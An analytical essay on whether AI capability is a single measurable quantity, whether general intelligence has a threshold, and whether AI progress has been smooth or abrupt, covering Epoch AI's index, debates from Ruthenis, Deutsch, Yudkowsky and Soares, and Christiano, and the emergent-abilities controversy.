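Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of about 126 and o1 (December 2024) about 142. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167. Since 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. If a model scores 50 percent on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, then by the formula a model 15 points higher, or about a year ahead at the recent rate, should score about 77 percent on WeirdML and 96 percent on ARC-AGI.

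The steady annual rise depends partly on the formula, though. Epoch AI assumed an S-shaped curve, and a different curve could rank the models in the same order but space them differently. The index is good evidence that newer models are better across many tests, but weaker evidence that some underlying quantity has grown at a steady pace.

The index predicts individual benchmark scores well on average, with a median correlation of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These figures overstate its accuracy, because the same benchmarks go into the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by chrisg777, describes a more demanding check from the paper behind the index. This check compared the combined capability scores with measurements of how long a task models can complete. Single benchmarks typically accounted for 62 percent of the variation in those measurements, and the combined scores accounted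 for more. A few single benchmarks accounted for more still, but this was probably noise, since there were 13 or fewer models to compare.

The departures from the index follow a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the main one after Claude, Anthropic's family of models. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models do better at software engineering, and worse at maths, than their overall scores predict. The software advantage has lasted through most generations. The maths gap may be closing, since the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both from 2026, are within one point of their overall scores.

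To compare fields in this way, Epoch AI also calculates the index from one field's benchmarks at a time. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in maths and 155 overall. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, five points are the difference between an expected score of 50 percent and one of 74 percent. But Epoch AI scales each field's index to match the overall one, so these numbers can't show whether models are improving faster in maths than in everything else.

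### Why a factor need not be an ability

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Language models' test scores can correlate for a similar reason. Newer models usually have more training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them) and tend to be better at almost everything. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any two tests would rank models that far apart in the same order.

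In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate ability from size. In psychology, "construct validity" means whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of reasoning task. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he removed the part of each score predictable from the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the average correlation fell to 0.48.

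By that measure, size accounts for some of the agreement between tests, but not most of it. Kearns nevertheless argues that the dominant factor largely reflects size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared and correlated moderately with size. When he included size in the analysis and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, he instead found two large factors, which accounted for 41 and 36 percent.

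His own comparisons suggest that the dominant factor disappeared because of the curve, not because he took account of size. When he used the curve but left out size, the result split in almost the same way, into 41 and 37 percent. This is still a reason for caution, because whether one factor dominates can depend on a technical choice about the shape of the scores.

Even a perfect correlation between the general factor and model size wouldn't show that there is one general ability. Adding parameters might improve one ability that raises every score, or it might improve many separate abilities at once, and either could produce the same correlations. A better test would be to deliberately change one ability and see whether the others change too. The contrasting effects of instruction training in the early models and Claude's long-standing advantage in software hint that they don't always do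 so, though neither piece of evidence comes from a controlled experiment.

The choice of tests can also inflate a factor. Nine of the twelve tests that Ilić and Gignac used came from one collection of exam questions, and three of those, on ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are close to being the same test. But the lowest correlation in their study, 0.35, was between two short tests from the same set of elementary maths questions, so we can't reliably predict which tests will correlate from their subjects. Developers add to the problem by aiming for high scores on well-known benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. If they aim at many benchmarks at once, those scores will rise together whether or not any more general ability has improved.

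Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models tests adapted from those psychologists use to examine particular mental functions. The combined result correlated at 0.86 with an average of ordinary benchmarks, which supports a general factor. But one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). Ten models are too few to put much weight on either figure.

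An older objection applies even to perfect data. Soon after Spearman proposed his factor, another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that tests can correlate without having any single ability in common. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated components and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 components, so their correlation will be about 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a general factor that explains about half the variance, much as it does in people. Yet a dozen such tests would almost certainly have no component common to all of them.

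The same reasoning applies to language models. A factor that describes differences between 156 models can't show whether any one of them solves problems with a single mechanism or with several. To find that out, researchers would have to look inside the model.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that evaluators should measure generality rather than intelligence. It defines generality as a system's expected performance across a range of tasks, which doesn't require a hidden property behind the scores. As evidence that "intelligence" benchmarks mislead, it notes that models with higher ARC-AGI scores don't always do better when people vote on which answers they prefer.

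Their proposal avoids Thomson's objection, but someone still has to decide how often each task counts, so the weighting problem returns. They also suggest a measure of generality, which is higher when a system's successes are concentrated within a narrow range of difficulty. They reason that a general system should succeed at everything up to some level and fail at everything harder. However, by their formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5. One that solves every task up to difficulty 2 gets only 1.2, although it can do everything the first system can and more. The measure is therefore useful only alongside a separate measure of how much a system can do.

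### Uneven models and a strong factor

People who use AI systems often call them jagged, meaning that they are excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others that seem no harder. The pattern puzzles show how large the gaps can be. Each puzzle is a grid with one piece missing, and the solver must find the rule and choose the missing piece. Haznitrama and colleagues used a set of picture puzzles made of shapes and a set of text puzzles made of strings of characters. With a choice of eight answers, GPT-5 got 54 percent of the text puzzles right, compared with 43 percent for a group of nine people. On the picture puzzles it got about 28 percent, while people in an earlier study averaged 81 percent. The best of the ten models got about 49 percent on the picture puzzles.

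A second test required searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any unnecessarily. In one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. People instead struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, and did nearly perfectly once they could see a record of their moves. The models had that record from the start, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version.

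All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may read pictures much better. But Claude's profile in maths and software was still uneven in 2026, though some of the gaps had become small.

Models can show both a strong general factor and jagged performance, because a factor describes how models differ from one another, while "jagged" usually describes how a model compares with people. Imagine three models that score 60, 70 and 80 on text puzzles and 20, 25 and 30 on picture puzzles. The correlation between the two tests is a perfect 1, and one factor explains all the variance. If people score 45 on the text puzzles and 80 on the picture puzzles, all three models are better than people at the first test and far worse at the second. This weakness doesn't affect the correlation because all the models share it.

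Explaining 75 percent of the variance also leaves more room for unevenness between models than it might seem. Variance is an average of squared differences, so if a quarter of it is unexplained, the typical error in predicting a score is half the original spread (the square root of a quarter). For Humanity's Last Exam, which has a loading of 0.77, the typical error is almost two thirds of the spread. One number can therefore give a good idea of which models are stronger overall and still predict poorly whether a particular model can do a particular job.

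### People, chess engines and thermostats

In Epoch AI's formula, a higher capability always means a higher expected score on every benchmark. People should therefore do better than GPT-5 on both kinds of pattern puzzle if their capability is higher, and worse on both if it is lower, but they did better on one and worse on the other. If those results are typical, no single capability value can be right for people on a scale that includes GPT-5. The index works for language models because newer models usually beat older ones on nearly all the benchmarks Epoch AI uses.

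The simplest systems on the gradualist's scale fit even less well. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent. A thermostat would score zero on every test, and a chess engine would have no scores in that range because it cannot read the questions. If someone added chess to the tests and a few hundred chess engines to the sample, the best chess players would have the worst scores on everything else, and the general factor would weaken.

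The factor supports the claim that intelligence is one quantity, but only for language models, which occupy a small part of the scale. It may not hold for more capable systems either. The models in these studies were mostly trained with similar methods on similar text, and a system trained very differently could have a profile of scores that the factor describes badly.

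## Is there a point at which a mind becomes generally intelligent?

A general factor only compares minds of one kind, so it can't show whether there is a threshold that some minds have crossed and others haven't. Several people who agree about little else think there is one, which would make one step on the gradualist's scale different from the rest. They argue from the theory of computation, which contains an all-or-nothing property, and from human evolution, in which a fairly modest change to the brain preceded an enormous change in what the species could do.

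### Turing-completeness

A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run. The term is named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who described such a machine in 1936. Simpler machines can't do this. For example, a machine with 100 internal states and no other memory can't reliably check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones. Rows of 0 to 100 opening brackets make 101 cases, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. If the same closing brackets then follow, it gives the same answer for both rows, even when only one of them matches. A machine with more states can handle longer rows, but any fixed number of states will fail when the rows are long enough.

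Once the machine can write on an endless strip of paper and read it back, then with suitable rules it can count any number of brackets, play chess, calculate taxes or imitate any other computer. No further improvement will add to the programs it can run.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about how to prevent misalignment, argued in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that general intelligence is binary in the same way. He reasoned that people can form a concept of anything that mathematics can describe. They can also think of many things as one, such as a long run of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market, and learn the rules that the whole follows, which differ from those of its parts. Some systems are too complex to hold in one's head, but pen and paper help, so Ruthenis considers this a limit on how much people can think about at once, not on what kinds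 of things they can understand.

Ruthenis defines general intelligence as the ability to build new concepts and to plan with any concept, including one the mind has only just built. Suppose you forget everything about tic-tac-toe, hear the rules again, and have an hour to prepare for some games against a machine that moves at random. He expects you to win easily. You would see from the rules that the centre square is a good move, without first playing out random games in your head. An animal, by contrast, can't plan with a concept it has no experience of, he thinks, so it has to taste a new fruit, and learns what the fruit is and whether it is good at the same time.

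Ruthenis says that this planning ability is all-or-nothing because it requires Turing-completeness, which is all-or-nothing. That doesn't follow, because an ability can vary by degrees even if something it requires does not. For example, a lamp needs a complete circuit to work, but a dimmer switch can still brighten it gradually.

He did not claim that a machine would become vastly more capable as soon as it crossed the threshold. The new ability might start out weak, with little computing power behind it and old habits overriding it most of the time. He noted that modern humans spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built civilisations. A system could therefore cross his threshold without a discontinuity in anything people measure, although he thought the weak stage would be short or easy to miss.

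### A very low bar

In the longest discussion under Ruthenis's post, a commenter accepts that computation has a sharp threshold, Turing-completeness, but thinks it is far too low to matter. Even Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, meets it. The rule has only eight cases, because each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. General-purpose computers passed the same threshold decades ago without becoming intelligent. A Turing-complete machine can run every program, but someone or something still has to find the useful ones.

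Adding a universal planner doesn't obviously help. AIXI, the mathematical ideal that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's scale, plans with every model of the world that a computer could run, which is as general as planning can be. Researchers have built approximations that real computers can run, but the commenter knew of no leap in performance from switching to them and thought other improvements had done much more. The commenter concluded that minds differ mainly in the concepts, habits and methods they have accumulated, and that these accumulate gradually.

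Ruthenis answered that the general planning algorithm is useful only when it has a rich stock of concepts and rules of thumb to work on. If it worked well in simple systems, he said, programmers would have discovered it last century and would be using it everywhere. This reasonably explains why AIXI's approximations disappoint. But he has then conceded that the amount of this content matters as well as the algorithm, and his argument doesn't show that today's systems lack the algorithm rather than the content.

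Other readers doubted that the threshold applies to real minds. No brain or computer has unlimited memory, so strictly speaking each is like the bracket checker, with an enormous but finite number of states. The threshold appears only if one ignores limits on memory and speed. Real people also differ widely in what they can model, and nobody can picture a space with 16 dimensions, though mathematicians can reason about one. Ruthenis can attribute these differences to memory, speed and practice, but then a superhuman AI system would presumably differ from people in the same ways, all of which come in degrees.

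If there were no threshold, Ruthenis would expect octopuses to often do things that worked well for them but that we were fundamentally unable to understand, and he would expect much of the universe to be beyond us. Since we see neither, he infers that human minds are fully general. The commenter replied that the world did start out incomprehensible to people, who made sense of it over many generations by pooling what they learned. The octopus evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because if an octopus did something for a reason that no human could grasp, we would probably call it instinct or luck.

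### Explaining everything

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks the threshold is instead the ability to create explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He thinks this ability sets people apart, and that a mind with it can in principle explain anything that can be explained. In a 2012 essay, republished by the Oxford Martin School, he started from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process to any level of detail. A brain is a physical object, so he concluded that a program that does what brains do must be possible.

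Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, uses the same principle to argue that a machine could never be to us as we are to insects. Human brains are general-purpose computers, he reasons, so they can think anything an AI system can, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. He still thinks generally intelligent machines would be as dangerous as people, because they would be people.

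In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, David Deutsch considered the suggestion that aliens might understand things we never could, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. He argued that if a special part of their brains made this possible, it would work by sending signals to the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so a person could have the device added.

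Patel asked whether this applied to everyone. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. When Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing, Deutsch said they could, leaving aside brain damage. He attributes the difference to the mind's "software", which includes culture and what people want, rather than the brain's hardware. For example, a friend of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel then brought up the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families, which correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that something nobody has measured, such as how adults treat a child at around the age of four, might cause the similarity. He gave no evidence that it does, and inherited differences in the brain are a simpler explanation.

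Patel and Deutsch also disagreed about whether cats are creative. A cat may climb onto a counter and jump at a door handle without ever having seen anyone do it. Patel thought the cat seemed to be making a guess and testing it, which looked like a limited form of creativity. Deutsch attributed the behavior to a sophisticated program in the cat's genes, like the one that lets a wolf dodge trees it has never seen. The answer matters a great deal to Deutsch's theory, because if creativity can be limited in cats, it may be limited in people too. But he gave no test for distinguishing real creativity from a very good program, and he thinks the human mind is itself a program.

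Even if Deutsch is right about what people could explain in principle, the limits he sets aside matter in practice. Suppose a person needs a thousand years to solve a problem that a machine can solve in an afternoon. Both can solve it in principle, but if they are competing, the machine wins. Technology could close the gap, but only for people who had it in time.

Deutsch also argued in the 2012 essay that we may be a single idea away from artificial general intelligence. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so he reasoned that the recipe for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a similar argument and finds it weak. People have invented many simple things before, yet large technological jumps have been rare. To expect one from AGI, we would need a strong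 reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions, and AI Impacts knew of none.

### Chimpanzees and the moon

The argument from human evolution does not depend on a theory of computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main structures, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but no extra module for engineering. The main visible difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but only humans have travelled to the moon.

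Yudkowsky and Soares see this as evidence of at least one threshold effect, in which adding slightly more of the same ingredients produces a large change, as when a little more uranium starts a runaway chain reaction. They don't claim to know what the threshold was. It could have been communication, the abstract concepts that made communication worth having, or a mixture of abilities that had to be good enough at once. They also don't say that AI systems will have the same threshold, since language models have had some knowledge of language and science from the start. A different missing piece, perhaps long-term memory, might have a similar effect once developers add it.

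Figures in their notes make the comparison with brain size look less useful. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase in about four years, or more than six triplings. If tripling the size of a mind were enough to take it from chimpanzee to human, we might expect one of those triplings to have stood out. But parameters aren't neurons, and the critical size may be larger than any of these models, or the threshold may depend on something other than size. The chimpanzee example therefore suggests that a threshold can exist, but it gives no way to locate one in AI.

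Deutsch also sees a difference in kind between apes and humans, but he doubts that brain size is the reason. He told Patel, as a guess, that one could probably install a human mind in an ape's brain by rewiring its neurons, because people use only a fraction of their memory at any moment.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their case for catastrophe doesn't depend on thresholds. It requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds would make the problem more urgent. If one lies at an unknown distance ahead, waiting until AI matches people at every mental task could leave very little time to respond. Refuting the argument from chimpanzees would therefore weaken their case for acting soon, but not their reason for expecting disaster.

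### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, who expected continuous progress, gave the most influential reply. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he argued that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. These abilities later gave humans a great advantage, but they have little to do with a chimpanzee's daily problems. It would therefore be unsurprising if some simple changes made chimpanzees much better at them. Evolution had not made those changes earlier because they didn't help survival or reproduction until circumstances changed.

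Suppose a farmer breeds beets only for size, and after a hundred generations they are huge but no sweeter. If later breeders select for sugar, sweetness may rise sharply within a few generations. Someone who saw only the graph of sweetness might think beets had crossed a threshold, when in fact the breeders had changed their goal.

AI developers have always aimed at useful abilities. If Christiano is right, an AI system somewhat below human level should be far more useful than a chimpanzee, and AI should not stay useless for a long time and then suddenly become useful. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, added that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI system would already change the world a great deal.

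AI Impacts takes a similar view of the evidence from hominids, the family of apes that includes humans. Evolution selected for short-term physical and social success. By that standard, it is unclear whether humans outdo earlier hominids by more than those hominids outdid other animals. If evolution had instead selected for what humans are good at, it could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat less capable.

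AI Impacts also considered the narrower claim that bigger brains bring disproportionate gains. If extra hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of performance, so they would not see a sudden gain. In people, Patel put the correlation between skull size and IQ at about 0.3, which means that skull size accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in IQ. AI Impacts called both arguments weak but left the question open. It would take them more seriously if individual humans were radically better than apes at some mental ability that evolution had plausibly been selecting for.

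Christiano's reply works only if developers don't overlook simple, powerful changes the way evolution did. In the discussion of Ngo's post, one commenter thought it obvious from human evolution that such changes to chimpanzees existed, and said the real question is whether people would miss the equivalent changes to AI systems. Developers probably won't miss many that raise scores on the tests they use every day. But an ability that shows up only over months of work, such as learning steadily on the job, is harder to measure and easier to neglect. The memory problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe involves this kind of ability, so their argument is less opposed to Christiano's than it looks.

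### Knowledge that no single brain invented

Humans had modern bodies and brains for a few hundred thousand years before anyone reached the moon, and for most of that time they were no closer to getting there than chimpanzees were. A threshold in brain evolution can't explain this delay on its own.

Researchers who study cultural evolution attribute most of the difference to knowledge that people inherit from one another. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, describes the Central Inuit, who lived in small groups in the Canadian Arctic, where winter temperatures average about −25°C. To survive, they had to know how to cure caribou skins, make thread and needles, and cut and stitch the skins into clothes. They built snow houses that stayed at about 10°C inside. They had no wood, so they carved lamps out of soapstone and burned seal fat in them for light, heat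 and cooking. A visitor with an equally good brain but none of this knowledge would be unlikely to work it all out in time to survive.

Deutsch agrees that inherited culture came first, although he still believes in a threshold. He argues that early humans could think creatively, because nobody can learn a complicated skill from others without guessing what each step is for. But they used this ability almost entirely to copy their elders. In a typical generation nobody invented anything, so the benefits of innovation can't have driven the evolution of the brain. He attributes the long standstill to cultures that suppressed new ideas. This explanation is hard to check so long afterwards, and small populations and frequent loss of skills could also have kept progress slow.

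A small improvement in learning could eventually make a huge difference. Suppose each generation of a group invents five techniques and passes on a fixed share of those it already has. In the long run, the number of techniques settles at 5 / (1 − the share passed on). A group that passes on half its techniques ends up with 10, one that passes on 90 percent with 50, and one that passes on 99 percent with 500. If nothing is lost, the number grows forever. At 99 percent, a group starting from nothing needs about 70 generations to get halfway to its limit, so the benefits would show up long after the improvement that caused them.

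In this model, there could be a threshold in how faithfully a group passes on what it knows, rather than in how intelligent its members are. AI Impacts likewise suspects that humans owe their success more to group intelligence, through innovations like language, than to vastly superior individuals. Ruthenis answers that no species could have language and culture without his all-or-nothing property, so the two explanations are the same, but this assumes what he needs to prove. His critic pointed out that culture alone is the simpler explanation, and that other animals also learn by watching each other and form abstract ideas.

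AI systems don't have to repeat this history. During training, a language model absorbs much of what people have written, and the finished model can be copied without loss. For AI, it matters more how well systems can keep and build on what they discover after training, and human evolution gives no reason to expect trouble at one particular level of ability.

### A step already taken

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks AI has already taken the important step to general intelligence. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he compares this step to the arrival of general-purpose computers, which he dates to the ENIAC machine in 1945. Machines before it did one job each. Computers have since become enormously faster, but none has made a comparable leap in the range of jobs it could do.

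On his account, AI had its own ENIAC moment when developers began training models to predict text and then using them interactively. These models can learn a new task from a description or a few examples in the conversation, without further training. He concludes that "a language model can do anything that can be described", though perhaps not as well as a person. He sees all progress since then as a steep improvement in performance, with no principled place to put a threshold for general intelligence.

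This has the same weakness as the argument from Turing-completeness, because being able to attempt every task doesn't mean being able to do them well. A model that wrote legal contracts, designed bridges and treated patients, all badly, would be general in Agüera y Arcas's sense but useless in practice. Making it reliable would be a change of degree by his definition, but could matter far more than the step he calls a change in kind.

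Agüera y Arcas also undermines his own date of around 2020 by arguing that a large enough network trained on a narrow task would end up learning the general one. For example, a system that learned to recognise handwriting from enough philosophical manuscripts could hold a written conversation about philosophy. He therefore sees a case for dating general AI to the 1940s, when engineers built the first simple machines that learned to predict sequences, one of which could do little more than follow a flashlight down a corridor. If general AI could be dated to either the 1940s or around 2020, its arrival was probably not a large step.

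He also doesn't think the consequences will be gradual. He classes AI among the major evolutionary transitions, rare events such as the origin of complex cells, in which separate things combine into a larger whole that then reproduces as one. He thinks humanity as a group is already superintelligent, while individuals are only fairly bright. (In one study he cites, most people couldn't correctly draw where a bicycle's pedals and chain go.) He thinks the big change happens to the whole society, whatever any single machine can do, and he seriously asks whether humanity will survive it.

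### What recent models suggest

The views differ in what they predict about AI.

| View | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Ruthenis | Larger language models of the existing kind stay below a line. A new design crosses it, and ability then rises sharply in every field at once. |
| Deutsch | A program that developers train to meet a fixed objective never creates new explanations. |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | At some unknown point, an ordinary improvement probably has an outsized practical effect. |
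| Christiano | Abilities that developers aim for become useful well below human level and improve without a sudden leap. |
| Cultural accumulation | Ability depends mainly on the stock of knowledge and methods a system can draw on, and needs no special algorithm. |
| Agüera y Arcas | Systems keep getting much better at tasks they can already attempt, with no further change in kind. |

Models from 2025 and 2026 fit the last three predictions better than the first. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to climb faster in 2024 and has risen fairly steadily since. An all-or-nothing property wouldn't produce a steady climb, even a faster one. The models were also useful for programming and writing while still failing at things most adults find easy, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

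Results on pattern puzzles are a more direct test of Ruthenis's view. In 2023 he thought language models had an immense store of ready-made methods but no fluid intelligence, the ability to work out new ones. One reader replied that a good test would find a modest amount of it, growing gradually. Psychologists often measure fluid intelligence with pattern puzzles, because solvers have to find a rule that nobody has told them. GPT-5 beats people on text puzzles but does far worse than them on picture puzzles, which would be odd if the ability were simply present or absent. Ruthenis could answer that GPT-5 has the general ability but is bad at interpreting images, or that it lacks the ability but was trained on enough similar text puzzles. Either answer would fit the scores.

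He anticipated this difficulty, writing that a weak general intelligence and a very good collection of ready-made methods would behave almost alike, and that we could tell them apart only with much better tools for examining a model's internal workings. That may be true, but then test scores can't show whether he is right, however steady or impressive they are.

Deutsch's position has fared worse where people can check his claims. He wrote in 2019 that every increase in AI's capabilities had come from narrowing the range of its possible "thoughts", as chess programs do when they ignore unpromising moves. Language models became more capable in almost the opposite way, by training on text about nearly everything. His central claim, that such systems can't create explanations, is harder to assess. He expects to recognize a real artificial mind when he sees one but distrusts testing for it, so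 his supporters and critics could disagree about whether a given piece of work by a model counts as creating an explanation.

Yudkowsky and Soares set no deadline for their prediction, so a few years of steady progress are only slight evidence against it. Human brains also grew gradually, and an observer who tracked their size for two million years would have had no warning of the moon landing.

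## Have AI systems improved smoothly or in jumps?

Whether progress counts as sudden depends on what was progressing and how much progress would have been normal. People who argue about AI often specify neither. One then cites an index that rises steadily, another cites a test that models failed in the spring and passed in the autumn, and both are right about the measure they chose.

### Years ahead of schedule

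AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. In one example, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly breaks from it.

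The group examined 38 trends, in areas from ship sizes to superconductors. Fifteen had at least one large jump, and 12 of those had one that was also robust. These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even so, large robust jumps accounted on average for only about 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a jump in technology. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to roughly twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, some 7,000 years ahead of the trend. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

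The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. As Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, no faster than a record-breaking ocean liner a few years later. Planes then became faster and flew farther year by year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly all the way across. When they could finally cover the 1,600 miles or so, in 1919, they beat the fastest liner by a factor of about four. For sending a military payload across the ocean, this was about 350 years of progress at once.

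Small changes in the measure can make a jump disappear. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross. The cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The choice of trend line matters too. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens faster and fits the earlier ships better.

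Two of the trends were about AI. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 never jumped ten years or more ahead of the trend, and Grace found the curve so smooth that a point four years ahead of it stood out. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest drew many researchers to deep learning, was also less than ten years ahead, though the contest had only two years of earlier results for comparison. Two trends can't show much about AI in general, and neither involves a language model.

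### Emergent abilities

The best-known claim that language models improve in jumps comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve for the smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then did far better at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion parameters.

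Experts also misjudged the effect of scale on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on one version of the test, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists abilities that appear in larger models but not smaller ones, including 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, and 51 from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams.

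In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from how the models were scored. BIG-Bench uses 39 preferred metrics, but more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under just two. One gives a point only if the model's answer exactly matches the correct one, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other option. Under either metric, a model can improve a great deal without gaining any points.

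They tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when they scored whole answers, but it improved gradually with model size when they scored the same answers by roughly how many digits were wrong. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models got whole answers right more often than chance, though too rarely for a short test to detect. On LaMDA, jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the score took account of the probability the model gave each option. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

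Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could make gradual improvement look like emergence. On six of their tasks, small models gave more probability to the correct answer as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. The work on LaMDA partly answers that objection, because choosing the most probable option is also an all-or-nothing rule.

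Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were still unpredictable in one sense, because the critics hadn't explained how to tell which metrics would show an abrupt improvement, or when.

### Twenty steps in a row

The effect of all-or-nothing scoring is easy to calculate. If a task has n steps, and a system gets each one right with probability p, then

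chance of complete success = p^n

Schaeffer and colleagues used this formula for the digits of a sum, but it applies to any task in which one mistake ruins the result. The table shows its values for a 20-step task. The last column gives the task length that the same system would complete about half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right out of 20, on average | Attempts with all 20 right | Steps in a task with 50% success |
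|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% | 69 |

Across the same four systems, the second column rises slowly, from 16 steps to almost 20, which would not look dramatic on its own. The third column goes from almost certain failure to fairly reliable success.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump in scores need not reflect a jump in the underlying skill. But "mirage" is a misleading word when only complete success counts, because the jump in usefulness is real. A program with one fatal bug doesn't run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit doesn't reach the right account. A customer who needs all 20 steps has no use for the first system but might pay well for the fourth.

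The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of language models. If mistakes cluster in the same attempts, more attempts will have none. A system that checks its own work can also recover from an error. Either effect raises the rate of complete success above the table's figures, but the curve still has a steep part.

### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

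Research since 2023 has shown that the way tests are scored explains many jumps but not all of them. The 2024 paper *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares models by their training loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, scores began to climb only after the loss fell below a certain value. The researchers found the same threshold when they used the kinds of continuous score that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend.

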